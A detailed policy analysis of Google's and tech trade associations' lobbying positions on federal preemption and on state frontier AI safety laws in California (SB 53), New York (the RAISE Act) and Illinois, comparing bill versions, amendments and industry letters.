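The Obernolte–Trahan draft was close to what TechNet had requested in March 2025. It also met Obernolte's condition that Congress shouldn't preempt state laws without putting federal rules in their place. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but argued that its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

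Axios' *Scoop* reported in June that the White House was negotiating a different deal with Blackburn, which would pair preemption of some state AI laws with bills on children's online safety and deepfakes. It also reported that the Obernolte–Trahan draft was no longer the likely vehicle. Blackburn's spokesperson said the package wouldn't be a "blanket pre-emption". *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that House members introduced the draft's audit and transparency rules as a separate bill in July.

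By December 2026 Congress still hadn't passed a law preempting state frontier AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt at preemption since the executive order, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws.

### Google and the associations in 2026

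The AI industry praised the White House framework in March, and ArcaMax cited NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, among those who welcomed it. NetChoice has therefore publicly supported a federal plan that included preemption, though the plan had more content than the 2025 moratorium. CCIA and INCOMPAS don't appear to have taken equally visible positions on the year's main drafts.

In its white paper, published on 25 June, three weeks after the Obernolte–Trahan draft, Google didn't endorse that bill or any other preemption proposal. It instead suggested a frontier AI regulatory organisation, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Google compared this to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The organisation would set safety standards and verify developers' practices before they released frontier models in the United States. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's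 chief executive, had proposed a similar body, and the idea was gaining momentum by July, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026).

The word "preempt" was central to Google's 2025 submission but doesn't appear in the white paper. Google wrote there that it had supported some state initiatives but that the federal government "should ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. This could mean that states should be free to add their own rules, or it could be a more tactful request for preemption. Google proposed that foreign governments automatically accept models verified by the new organisation, but didn't say whether American states would have to accept them too.

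Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, discussed the plan in July on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). He argued for "light-touch" regulation and said Congress and the administration were still working out how to fit it together with federal testing and existing law. He didn't call for preemption.

Google was also inconsistent about how binding the federal rules should be. In the white paper, it wrote that developers could eventually be required to have their models independently audited. But in his announcement of the paper, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) described the audits as "voluntary". If Congress replaced state laws with audits that developers could refuse, the result would be closer to the 2025 moratorium than to a federal standard.

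## California's SB 53

Google took no public position on SB 53, the bill that Senator Scott Wiener wrote to replace SB 1047. Five associations that Google funds opposed it, some outright and some unless legislators amended it. The San Francisco Standard reported that Alphabet also lobbied against it. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025 as a small bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. The first Senate committee to analyse it had received no letters of opposition, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a page that collects the bill's versions and analyses. The Senate passed the bill in May by 37 votes to 0.

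Wiener was also waiting for a report that Newsom had commissioned after the veto from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group's three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The final report, published in June, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check. On 8 July Wiener rewrote the bill to include many of the recommendations, and by 16 July six associations had registered some form of opposition. The Senate approved the final text on 13 September by 29 votes to eight, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

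### What the law requires and leaves out

SB 53 requires a transparency report with every new frontier model, in addition to the safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower channel that later state laws copied. According to an 11 September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a small frontier developer only has to give basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can put all this in a model card, which companies like Google already publish with new models.

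Large developers must review their frameworks every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

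SB 53 leaves out nearly everything in SB 1047 that could have stopped a company from training or releasing a model. It has no ban on releasing dangerous models, no shutdown requirement, no audits and no new oversight board. It also omits SB 1047's rules for cloud computing customers, which would have directly affected Google's business. Because each company sets its own safety standard, a company with a weak framework could comply by publishing it honestly and following it.

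### Which amendments the associations had asked for

The bill was at its strictest in late July, after the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added yearly audits from 2030, a scale of penalties and a duty for developers to disclose the capability thresholds they use at a hearing on 16 July. The committee supported the disclosure duty by citing Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reported that the model had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks. It reasoned that developers already relied on such thresholds, and that outside experts could test models against them if the thresholds were known.

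Legislators then weakened the bill twice, first as it left the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 29 August and again on 5 September. The privacy committee wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The table compares the changes with a July letter from CalChamber's coalition, which the committee quoted at length.

| Change after July | Had CalChamber's coalition asked for it? |
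|---|---|
| No third-party audits | Not in the letter, which predates the audit requirement |
| Maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million | Not in the letter, which predates the $10 million figure |
| Contractors lose whistleblower protection | Partly: wanted them out of the definition of "employee" |
| Internal-use risk assessments stay confidential | Not specifically: wanted less detailed disclosure in general |
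| Attorney general can't redefine which developers the law covers | Yes |
| "Dangerous capability" merged into "catastrophic risk" | Yes |
| Risk definition excludes public information, lawful federal activity and harms to which the model didn't materially contribute | Yes |
| Model cards can serve as transparency reports | Yes |
| False statements allowed if reasonable and in good faith | Partly: wanted the law to cover only intentional or reckless falsehoods |
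| Stolen model weights reportable only after death or injury | Not specifically: complained of "vague triggers" |
| Revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million | No: objected to singling out large developers |
| Cities and counties can't pass their own rules | Not in the letter |

The coalition got much of what it wanted on definitions and paperwork. Its July requests did not include the changes that safety advocates minded most, such as the loss of audits. It may have requested those changes later or in private, or others may have requested them.

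The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million was less generous than it looks. In the July version, the $10 million maximum applied only to a repeat violation that was both knowing and dangerous, and a first violation of that kind already had a maximum of $1 million. An accidental, harmless violation, such as a late document, carried a maximum penalty of $10,000, and a company had 30 days to correct its first one. The final law has a single maximum of $1 million for all violations, with the amount depending on severity, and no period for corrections.

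In September the coalition complained about "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". A court is unlikely to impose the maximum for a harmless mistake, but the coalition was right that the July version had treated such mistakes more leniently. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* made the opposite complaint, calculating that $1 million for an incident that kills or injures 50 people comes to $20,000 per life. But the fine doesn't set a value on lives, because SB 53 penalises companies for failing to publish, report or follow their own frameworks, not for causing deaths.

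The coalition worried that calling contractors "employees" in one law might lead to their misclassification in others, so it suggested a separate term, "covered person", that would still have protected them. Legislators went further than the coalition had asked and removed contractors' protection altogether. The privacy committee pointed out that this excludes outside auditors and red-teamers, who test models by trying to elicit unwanted behavior. Anthropic, which supported the bill, had asked for contractors to be left out of SB 1047 and gave technical advice on SB 53, so the change may be due as much to Anthropic as to the bill's opponents.

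The July version would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The final law instead requires them to send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and exempts the summaries from public records requests. This is a substantial loss because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The coalition still objected, calling the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries.

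The change on stolen model weights is harder to defend. The July version required developers to report the theft itself. Now they can wait until someone has died or been hurt, when a warning is much less useful. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards.

It isn't clear who secured each amendment. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions, and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet. When asked who had been involved in individual edits, Wiener's staff told the paper they were "unable to answer these questions". Encode, another sponsor, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments,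 according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. In the signing announcement from the California Governor's Office (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation".

Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so his office could probably have obtained most of these changes without the associations' help. But the new definitions closely match the July letter, which suggests that someone in the negotiations was working from the coalition's list or a very similar one.

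### The associations' positions

| Date (2025) | Associations | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose |
| 16 July | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet, Insights Association | Oppose unless amended |
| 12 August | Consumer Technology Association (CTA) | Asked Newsom to oppose the bill, and to veto it if it passed unchanged |
| 11 September | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, CTA, BSA, Los Angeles County Business Federation | Oppose |
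| 11 September | CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet, Insights Association | Oppose unless amended |
| Before the signing on 29 September | CCIA, Chamber of Progress | Asked Newsom for a veto |

The July and September positions come from the privacy committee's two analyses. The August position comes from a letter by the Consumer Technology Association (2025) that also covered four other AI bills. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update the positions listed in its September analysis, because the latest amendments were only a few days old.

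SB 53 drew much less opposition than SB 1047 had in 2024. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047, while the September analysis of SB 53 lists nine. Google funds five of the nine: Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet. All five had also opposed SB 1047, as had NetChoice and SIIA, which aren't on the SB 53 list.

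CCIA's opposition to SB 53 hardened even as legislators weakened the bill. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that CCIA had offered to drop its opposition in exchange for changes, but still joined Chamber of Progress in calling for a veto after legislators made many of them. CCIA may not have gotten the changes it cared about most. Or, because the final text could no longer be amended, asking for a veto may have been its only alternative to giving up. After the signing, CCIA (2025) said it remained concerned about the cumulative effect of SB 53 and another new AI law on innovation, but by then it was concentrating on two bills that Newsom hadn't yet decided.

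### Arguments about scope

CalChamber's coalition argued that the bill's coverage should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. Its July and September letters both cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a highly capable model with comparatively few resources. Newsom's experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on "developer-level properties" because small companies can build risky models.

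This criticism of the $500 million revenue threshold is fair, but the coalition overstated it. In September, the coalition told Wiener that the bill covered powerful models only if their developer had at least $500 million in revenue, but the transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections also apply to smaller frontier developers. The coalition also didn't propose a specific risk test in the letters that the committee quoted. Without one, its argument supported regulating more companies, including startups that the associations usually want to protect.

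Chamber of Progress made nearly the opposite argument, complaining in its July letter that startups would have to prepare for every conceivable misuse of their models, including "speculative or unrealistic" ones. But the bill applied only to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which the sponsors pointed out costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Chamber of Progress also objected in the letter to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which came from an earlier version of the bill and was no longer in the July text.

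The coalition's better point was that the bill should state that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated company has substantially changed the model. Otherwise, it argued, a developer might have to report incidents involving systems it can't see or control. The final law's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a developer that never learns of one doesn't have to report it. But the law doesn't clearly define when a heavily modified model stops being the original developer's, which matters most to companies that release their models openly.

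### Trade secrets and security

The July version of the bill required developers to describe their safety practices "in specific detail", including how they protect model weights from theft. The coalition compared this to a bank publishing a map of its security cameras. Newsom's experts had advised companies to share general information about risks freely but to be careful with details of specific vulnerabilities.

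The July text already let companies redact anything that would endanger their cybersecurity or trade secrets, which answered much of the complaint. The September text also removed the demand for "specific detail". The remaining dispute was over the duty to explain redactions. Chamber of Progress thought even the explanations might expose business strategies or weaknesses, and the coalition wanted companies to be able to omit sensitive information without justifying it. But without a justification, readers couldn't tell a security precaution from an embarrassing omission, and the law already lets a company keep its explanation vague where a fuller one would do harm. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also gives the state no right to inspect what a company has redacted.

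The coalition also argued that existing law already protected employees who blow the whistle on illegal acts or unsafe workplaces, and that AI didn't need special rules. The privacy committee relied on the experts' answer that a company can act dangerously without breaking any law, for example by releasing a model without running the tests it promised. The coalition was right that "specific and substantial danger" is a subjective standard, but this is at least as much a problem for whistleblowers as for companies, because an employee who misjudges it could lose protection.

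The sponsors generally replied that the bill required little that the companies weren't already doing. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a press release that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models and establish safety protocols, and that SB 53 "codifies" them. Those commitments make it hard to argue that the framework requirement would be ruinous, at least for Google, but they don't address the associations' objections to the parts of the bill that went beyond existing practice, such as the quarterly reports to the state. On 24 September, a coalition of supporters that included Encode (2025) urged Newsom to sign, arguing that policymakers had failed to act in time on social media and that many of the same companies were now leading the race in AI.

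### What Google itself did

Neither of the privacy committee's 2025 analyses of SB 53 lists Google as a supporter or opponent. When the bill was signed, the San Francisco Public Press reported that Google "has not taken a public position". Google had registered a position on the earlier SB 1047 and sent legislators a long letter.

The San Francisco Standard's report that Alphabet lobbied against SB 53 is consistent with this, since a company can lobby in private, but it conflicts somewhat with trackers of company positions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, cites a Standard article in its entry for Google DeepMind but mentions only the opposition of TechNet, an "industry group" that represents Google.

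TechNet's opposition to SB 53 is poor evidence that Google opposed it, because Anthropic also belongs to TechNet and endorsed the bill. The tracker also simplifies TechNet's position, which was "oppose unless amended" in both July and September. It also treats companies differently, listing Meta as having "no public stance" on SB 53 although Meta has also belonged to TechNet.

CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) found that Google spent more than $3.5 million in 2025 on lobbying related to "technology budget funding and generative artificial intelligence". That description would fit SB 53, but also many other AI bills before the legislature. Google had spent about $10 million in 2024, when it was fighting both AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism, so the drop doesn't show that it cared less about frontier models. Even a state filing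 that listed SB 53 wouldn't show which side Google took.

CalMatters also found that Google gave $10,000 to a nonprofit in June 2025 at Wiener's request, which California calls a behested payment. Wiener's office didn't comment. The sum is tiny compared with Google's lobbying budget, and Wiener added the bill's main duties a few weeks later, so the payment is weak evidence of either influence or goodwill. Google also gave $5 million to California Leads, a political committee funded almost entirely by Google and Meta, but nothing links that contribution to SB 53 in particular.

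Google probably lobbied privately against SB 53, or at least parts of it. The Standard reported that it did, and in March 2025 Google had asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. It is unknown whether Google wanted to defeat the bill or only weaken it, since "lobbied against" could describe a request for a veto or a meeting about the definition of a safety incident. Google may have stayed silent in public because it disliked the bill but didn't want to be seen opposing transparency, or because it had decided it could live with the final text.

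### Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic was the only major developer to endorse the bill before it passed. It wasn't on the July list of supporters but had joined by September. In a letter quoted by the privacy committee, it said it would prefer federal rules but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It argued that SB 53 would formalise what it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were already doing. Without a law, it expected competition to tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. That argument has some force for Google too, because a company that intends to keep its safety commitments benefits when its rivals have to keep theirs.

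According to the news report *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat companies that followed federal or international safety frameworks as complying with state rules. The letter did not mention SB 53 by name. The final law partly matches this request, since it lets California accept an equivalent federal standard but has no such provision for European rules. Lima-Strong reported that, after the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government".

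Meta called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. In July, it had put $20 million into a political committee to support state candidates who favour fewer AI rules, according to CalMatters. GovTech described Meta and OpenAI as among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents", but the Future of Life Institute recorded no public stance for either. The companies' statements in late September may have been mild because they had lost, or because the amendments had satisfied them. KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, suggests the second explanation.

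### Google's duties since January 2026

SB 53 has applied to Google since January 2026. The company could comply with much of the law by adapting its existing Frontier Safety Framework and model cards.

Outsiders can check only part of Google's compliance. They can read its framework and transparency reports, apart from any redactions, and compare each new model card with the list of required contents. They can't see its incident reports or its summaries of risks from internal use. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers, but with the information combined and anonymised. The San Francisco Public Press named only five Bay Area companies that the law covers, so readers may still be able to guess which one a report describes.

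Google wrote in its June 2026 white paper that it had supported some state initiatives, but nothing in its public record on SB 53 up to the signing suggests that the bill was one of them.

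## New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, while California's SB 53 was still a small bill about whistleblowers and public computing. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Five associations that Google funds opposed the bill, and four of them asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. She signed it on 19 December, on condition that legislators replace nearly all of it with text modelled on SB 53. Google itself doesn't appear to have taken a public position.

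### The bill as passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. Bores said he had narrowed and simplified the approach of California's vetoed SB 1047, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*. His bill left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, rules for cloud computing customers and new oversight board, but kept its ban on releasing dangerous models.

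The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It also covered some smaller models made by "knowledge distillation", or training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Without that rule, a developer could have copied a dangerous model's abilities into one below the threshold. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* pointed out that the bill would probably have covered Safe Superintelligence, a lab with no product to sell, because the threshold was based on spending rather than revenue.

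"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. Before deploying a model, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including the theft of model weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm.

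The bill then banned any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban applied whether or not a company's own tests revealed such a risk, so a company that tested carelessly and found nothing could still have broken the law. Transformer described the ban more narrowly, as applying when a company's own tests revealed the risk. The bill's definition of "deploy" also included the developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so the ban could have applied to a model that Google used only internally.

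The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under "strict liability", which is only half right. The attorney general wouldn't have had to prove that the developer knew about the risk, but would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable. Under the RAISE Act as passed, unlike under SB 53, a company could have published and followed its safety framework and still been barred from releasing its model.

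The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which would have been the more serious threat to Google because blocking a new Gemini model for a few months would almost certainly have cost the company more than $30 million.

### The letters to legislators

R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) is a joint letter to legislative leaders dated 12 May. Eight organisations signed it: Chamber of Progress, SIIA, BSA, CCIA, Engine, NetChoice, R Street and TechFreedom. Google funds at least five of them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute signed as an individual.

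The signatories were responding to the original bill, New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which was considerably tougher than the one that passed. They objected to yearly independent audits and to fines based on a developer's computing costs, both of which were in the bill. They also warned that it might require "affirmative approval" before a model's release, but it contained no such requirement. They complained that fines would depend on "personnel headcount", but the bill's penalty of up to $10,000 per employee applied only to employees whom the company had silenced or punished for reporting dangers.

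Their complaint that New York would regulate developers with no ties to the state was fair because the original bill had no geographical limit. Four days after the letter, legislators limited the bill to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. In practice, that limit still covers any model available nationwide.

CCIA (2025) wrote separately on 3 June, asking the Assembly to hold the bill without a vote. Its main new objection was to a clause that voided contract terms shifting liability to users. Open-source licences usually include a liability release, and CCIA argued that developers of open models "cannot function" without one. But the clause voided only terms about liability for violating the RAISE Act itself, so it would not have affected ordinary disclaimers covering other kinds of damage.

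Legislators deleted the clause anyway on 9 June, along with the audits and whistleblower protections. On 17 June, CCIA (2025) publicly urged Hochul to veto the bill, still objecting that it would ban these standard legal safeguards. CCIA probably reused its earlier argument without checking it against the final text.

### NetChoice's case for a veto

NetChoice sent Hochul its own veto request on the same day. The letter, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), is the most complete statement of the associations' case.

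Patrick Hedger, NetChoice's policy director, argued that the bill would add to a "potentially contradictory" patchwork of state laws. No state had a frontier AI law at the time, and he didn't name a law that contradicted the bill. The patchwork argument became stronger in September, when California enacted a law whose size threshold and definition of harm differed from the bill's. Hedger also claimed that the bill would put companies based in New York at a competitive disadvantage. But it covered models developed or used in New York, wherever the developer had its headquarters, so a Californian company serving New Yorkers would have had the same duties.

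Hedger's second argument was that the bill punished developers instead of criminals. Nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, he wrote. This misdescribes the bill in two ways. It gave victims no right to sue, and its penalties were for a developer's own failures, such as releasing a model without safeguards. It also said that harm inflicted by another person didn't count as the developer's unless three conditions were met:

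- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

CCIA's claim that developers would be responsible for "unforeseeable uses" therefore contradicted the text that passed. Its June letter had more basis, because the only test in the version then before legislators was whether the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. Gounardes preferred a different car analogy, asking, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" (New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025)). His analogy is closer to the bill, which regulated the product's safety and not the user's conduct.

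The objection to vague terms was much stronger. Hedger listed "unreasonable risk", "reasonable protections" and "appropriately reduce", which the bill did not define. Courts routinely apply reasonableness standards, but they usually have earlier cases or established professional practice to guide them. They would have had almost none of either for the release of a frontier model. The libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, criticized the bill for giving the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. Hochul shared some of this concern, writing in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

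Hedger also predicted that uncertainty would slow AI research in New York, and the joint letter had mentioned the state's 2,000 AI startups, but hardly any startup spends $100 million on training. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a clause-by-clause commentary, responded to a similar claim about 9,000 startups by noting that "exactly zero" of them would have had to do anything. As with SB 1047, the more plausible worry was about indirect effects. Andrews reports in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, told legislators that companies would probably stop offering advanced models in New York.

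### The compelled-speech objection

NetChoice's last argument, new to the debate over these bills, relied on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that a California law compelled speech because it required online businesses to report on how their services might harm children, and so to give their opinion on those harms. Hedger argued that requiring AI companies to describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm" raised the same problem.

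The comparison has some force because writing a safety protocol, unlike reporting a calorie count, requires judging which risks matter and which precautions are good enough. But the California law required businesses to assess children's exposure to harmful content, which is itself a question about speech. The RAISE Act's requirements concerned weapons, crimes and deaths, where the state's interest is easier to defend. The court's rulings also don't bind federal judges in New York.

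The argument applies to the duty to publish a protocol but not to the release ban, which restricts what a company does rather than what it says. The publication duty closely resembles what companies like Google already did voluntarily and what SB 53 later required. Because the bill had a severability clause, a court that accepted the argument could have struck down the disclosure rules and left the ban in force, which would have been an odd result.

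The final law consists mostly of disclosure rules, so it is more exposed to this compelled-speech objection than the version NetChoice criticized. The federal government might raise the objection too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists compelled speech among the possible grounds for a challenge under President Trump's executive order on state AI laws.

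### The sponsors' reply

Bores told Andrews that the bill held companies to "even less than what they promised" the White House in 2023 and an international summit in Seoul in 2024. He told Transformer that companies had broken the spirit of those promises by releasing models without public safety reports, and that a law was needed to counter the "extremely strong incentive to take a shortcut".

Bores had a point even about the release ban. The Seoul commitments, which Google signed, include a promise not to deploy a model if the company can't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But the companies set those thresholds themselves, while under the RAISE Act a court would have made the final decision. Bores leaves this big difference out of his comparison.

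Both sponsors accepted that a federal law would be better than a state one, but Gounardes told Transformer that Congress seemed unable to "legislate its way out of a paper bag." Bores said that "the optimal version is one that exists."

### Hochul's rewrite

New York's governor can wait months to act on a bill, because the period for signing it starts only when she asks the legislature to send it. According to Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, she then has ten days while the legislature is in session or 30 days when it isn't, and a bill she hasn't acted on by the end of the year dies. This gives her a lot of leverage. She can offer to sign a bill if legislators promise to pass a second bill, known as a chapter amendment, that changes the first. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) suggested in June that she might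 do this with the RAISE Act.

Hochul sent the sponsors her changes on 9 December. She had replaced the original bill with text almost identical to SB 53, according to sources quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). After ten days of negotiation, she signed the June version in return for an agreement to amend it. Legislators passed the replacement in March 2026, and she signed it on 27 March. The June version was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, so its release ban was apparently in effect for eight days.

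The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares it with the earlier versions and with the complaints in the associations' letters.

| Provision | Original bill, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final law | Associations' complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | Yes | No | NetChoice: "unreasonable risk" is too vague |
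| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | Joint letter: slows releases |
| Ban on shifting liability to users | Yes | No | No | CCIA: harms open models |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No | None |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | Joint letter: shouldn't depend on computing costs |
| Injunctions | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | None |
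| Size test for the heaviest duties | $100 million in computing costs | $100 million in computing costs | $500 million in revenue | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | None |

The first change to the penalties helped the biggest companies most. It left the maximum penalty the same for a developer that had spent $200 million on computing, raised it for those that had spent less, and greatly lowered it for those that had spent billions, as Google presumably had.

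Some changes went against the industry. Hochul's first draft had a flat maximum penalty of $1 million, according to The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, so the sponsors seem to have won the higher figure for repeat violations. The final law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write new rules, including extra reporting requirements. Large developers must register with the office and pay for its work. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the law omits the June version's three conditions on responsibility for other people's actions. These conditions were the associations' best protection against their main fear, though they matter less in a law that doesn't ban any release.

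### How much the associations won

The associations got rid of most of what they had criticised, but they did not stop the law. NetChoice had wanted Hochul to leave AI regulation to the federal government. Instead, she adopted the approach of California's bill, which CCIA and Chamber of Progress had asked Governor Newsom to veto less than three months earlier. Her changes addressed much of the objection about a patchwork of state laws and removed the vaguest prohibition, but they did not address the objection about compelled speech.

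Tech:NYC got more of what it wanted. It had urged Hochul to veto the bill, according to the National Law Review. Its president, Julie Samuels, wrote in *Tech:NYC’s Statement After the Conclusion of the 2025 New York Legislative Session* that the legislation "misses the mark". She also said the group supported balanced rules on safety and transparency. By December, Tech:NYC was asking for changes like those Hochul made, and Samuels later thanked the governor in *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*.

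The American Prospect reported that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who also opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. It said her changes tilted towards the industry's demands, which they did. But SB 53 had also given her an easier option than a veto, because she could sign a safety law that matched California's and point out that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 may have influenced her more than the associations' letters did.

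### Google's own position

Published accounts of the bill don't mention a letter, testimony or lobbying filing by Google. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index of AI companies lists only the opposition of Tech:NYC and CCIA under Google's name. Google may still have lobbied, and New York's public lobbying records could contain a filing that nobody has reported. Transformer used those records to trace more than $250,000 in contracts signed by the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm a16z.

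Google probably also had a chance to comment in private. Bores told Transformer that he had sent early drafts to the top AI companies affected by the bill, and that some responded with "very substantive engagement". He didn't name the companies, but Google is one of the top AI companies.

Google helped fund the arguments in the associations' letters, but some are closer to its known views than others. NetChoice's call for a national approach matches Google's March 2025 request to the Trump administration. CCIA's concern about open models fits Meta better, since Google doesn't release the weights of its main Gemini models. Google has a seat on CCIA's board, so it could have objected to the letter, but it had little reason to oppose an argument that helped another member and didn't hurt Google.

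## Independent audits: the 2026 bills in Illinois and Massachusetts

Legislators in California and New York removed independent audit requirements from their frontier AI bills before passing them. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require such audits, and the Massachusetts Senate voted for a stricter requirement that outsiders assess the models themselves. NetChoice and CCIA asked the governor of Illinois to veto the bill, while OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Google doesn't appear to have taken a public position in Illinois, but it reportedly opposed the Massachusetts proposal.

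### The Illinois audit

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 315 became law unusually fast. According to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, legislators announced it on 13 May 2026 in a package of eight bills, and the Senate passed it the following week by 52 to 5. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that both chambers had passed it by 29 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

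Most of the Illinois law follows the same template as California's and New York's, though some duties start later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for both the safety framework and the audit. From 2027, large developers must register with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of its costs.

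The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the yearly audit to one section, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and misleading statements. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer meets its duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Some summaries suggest a broader scope. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the act.

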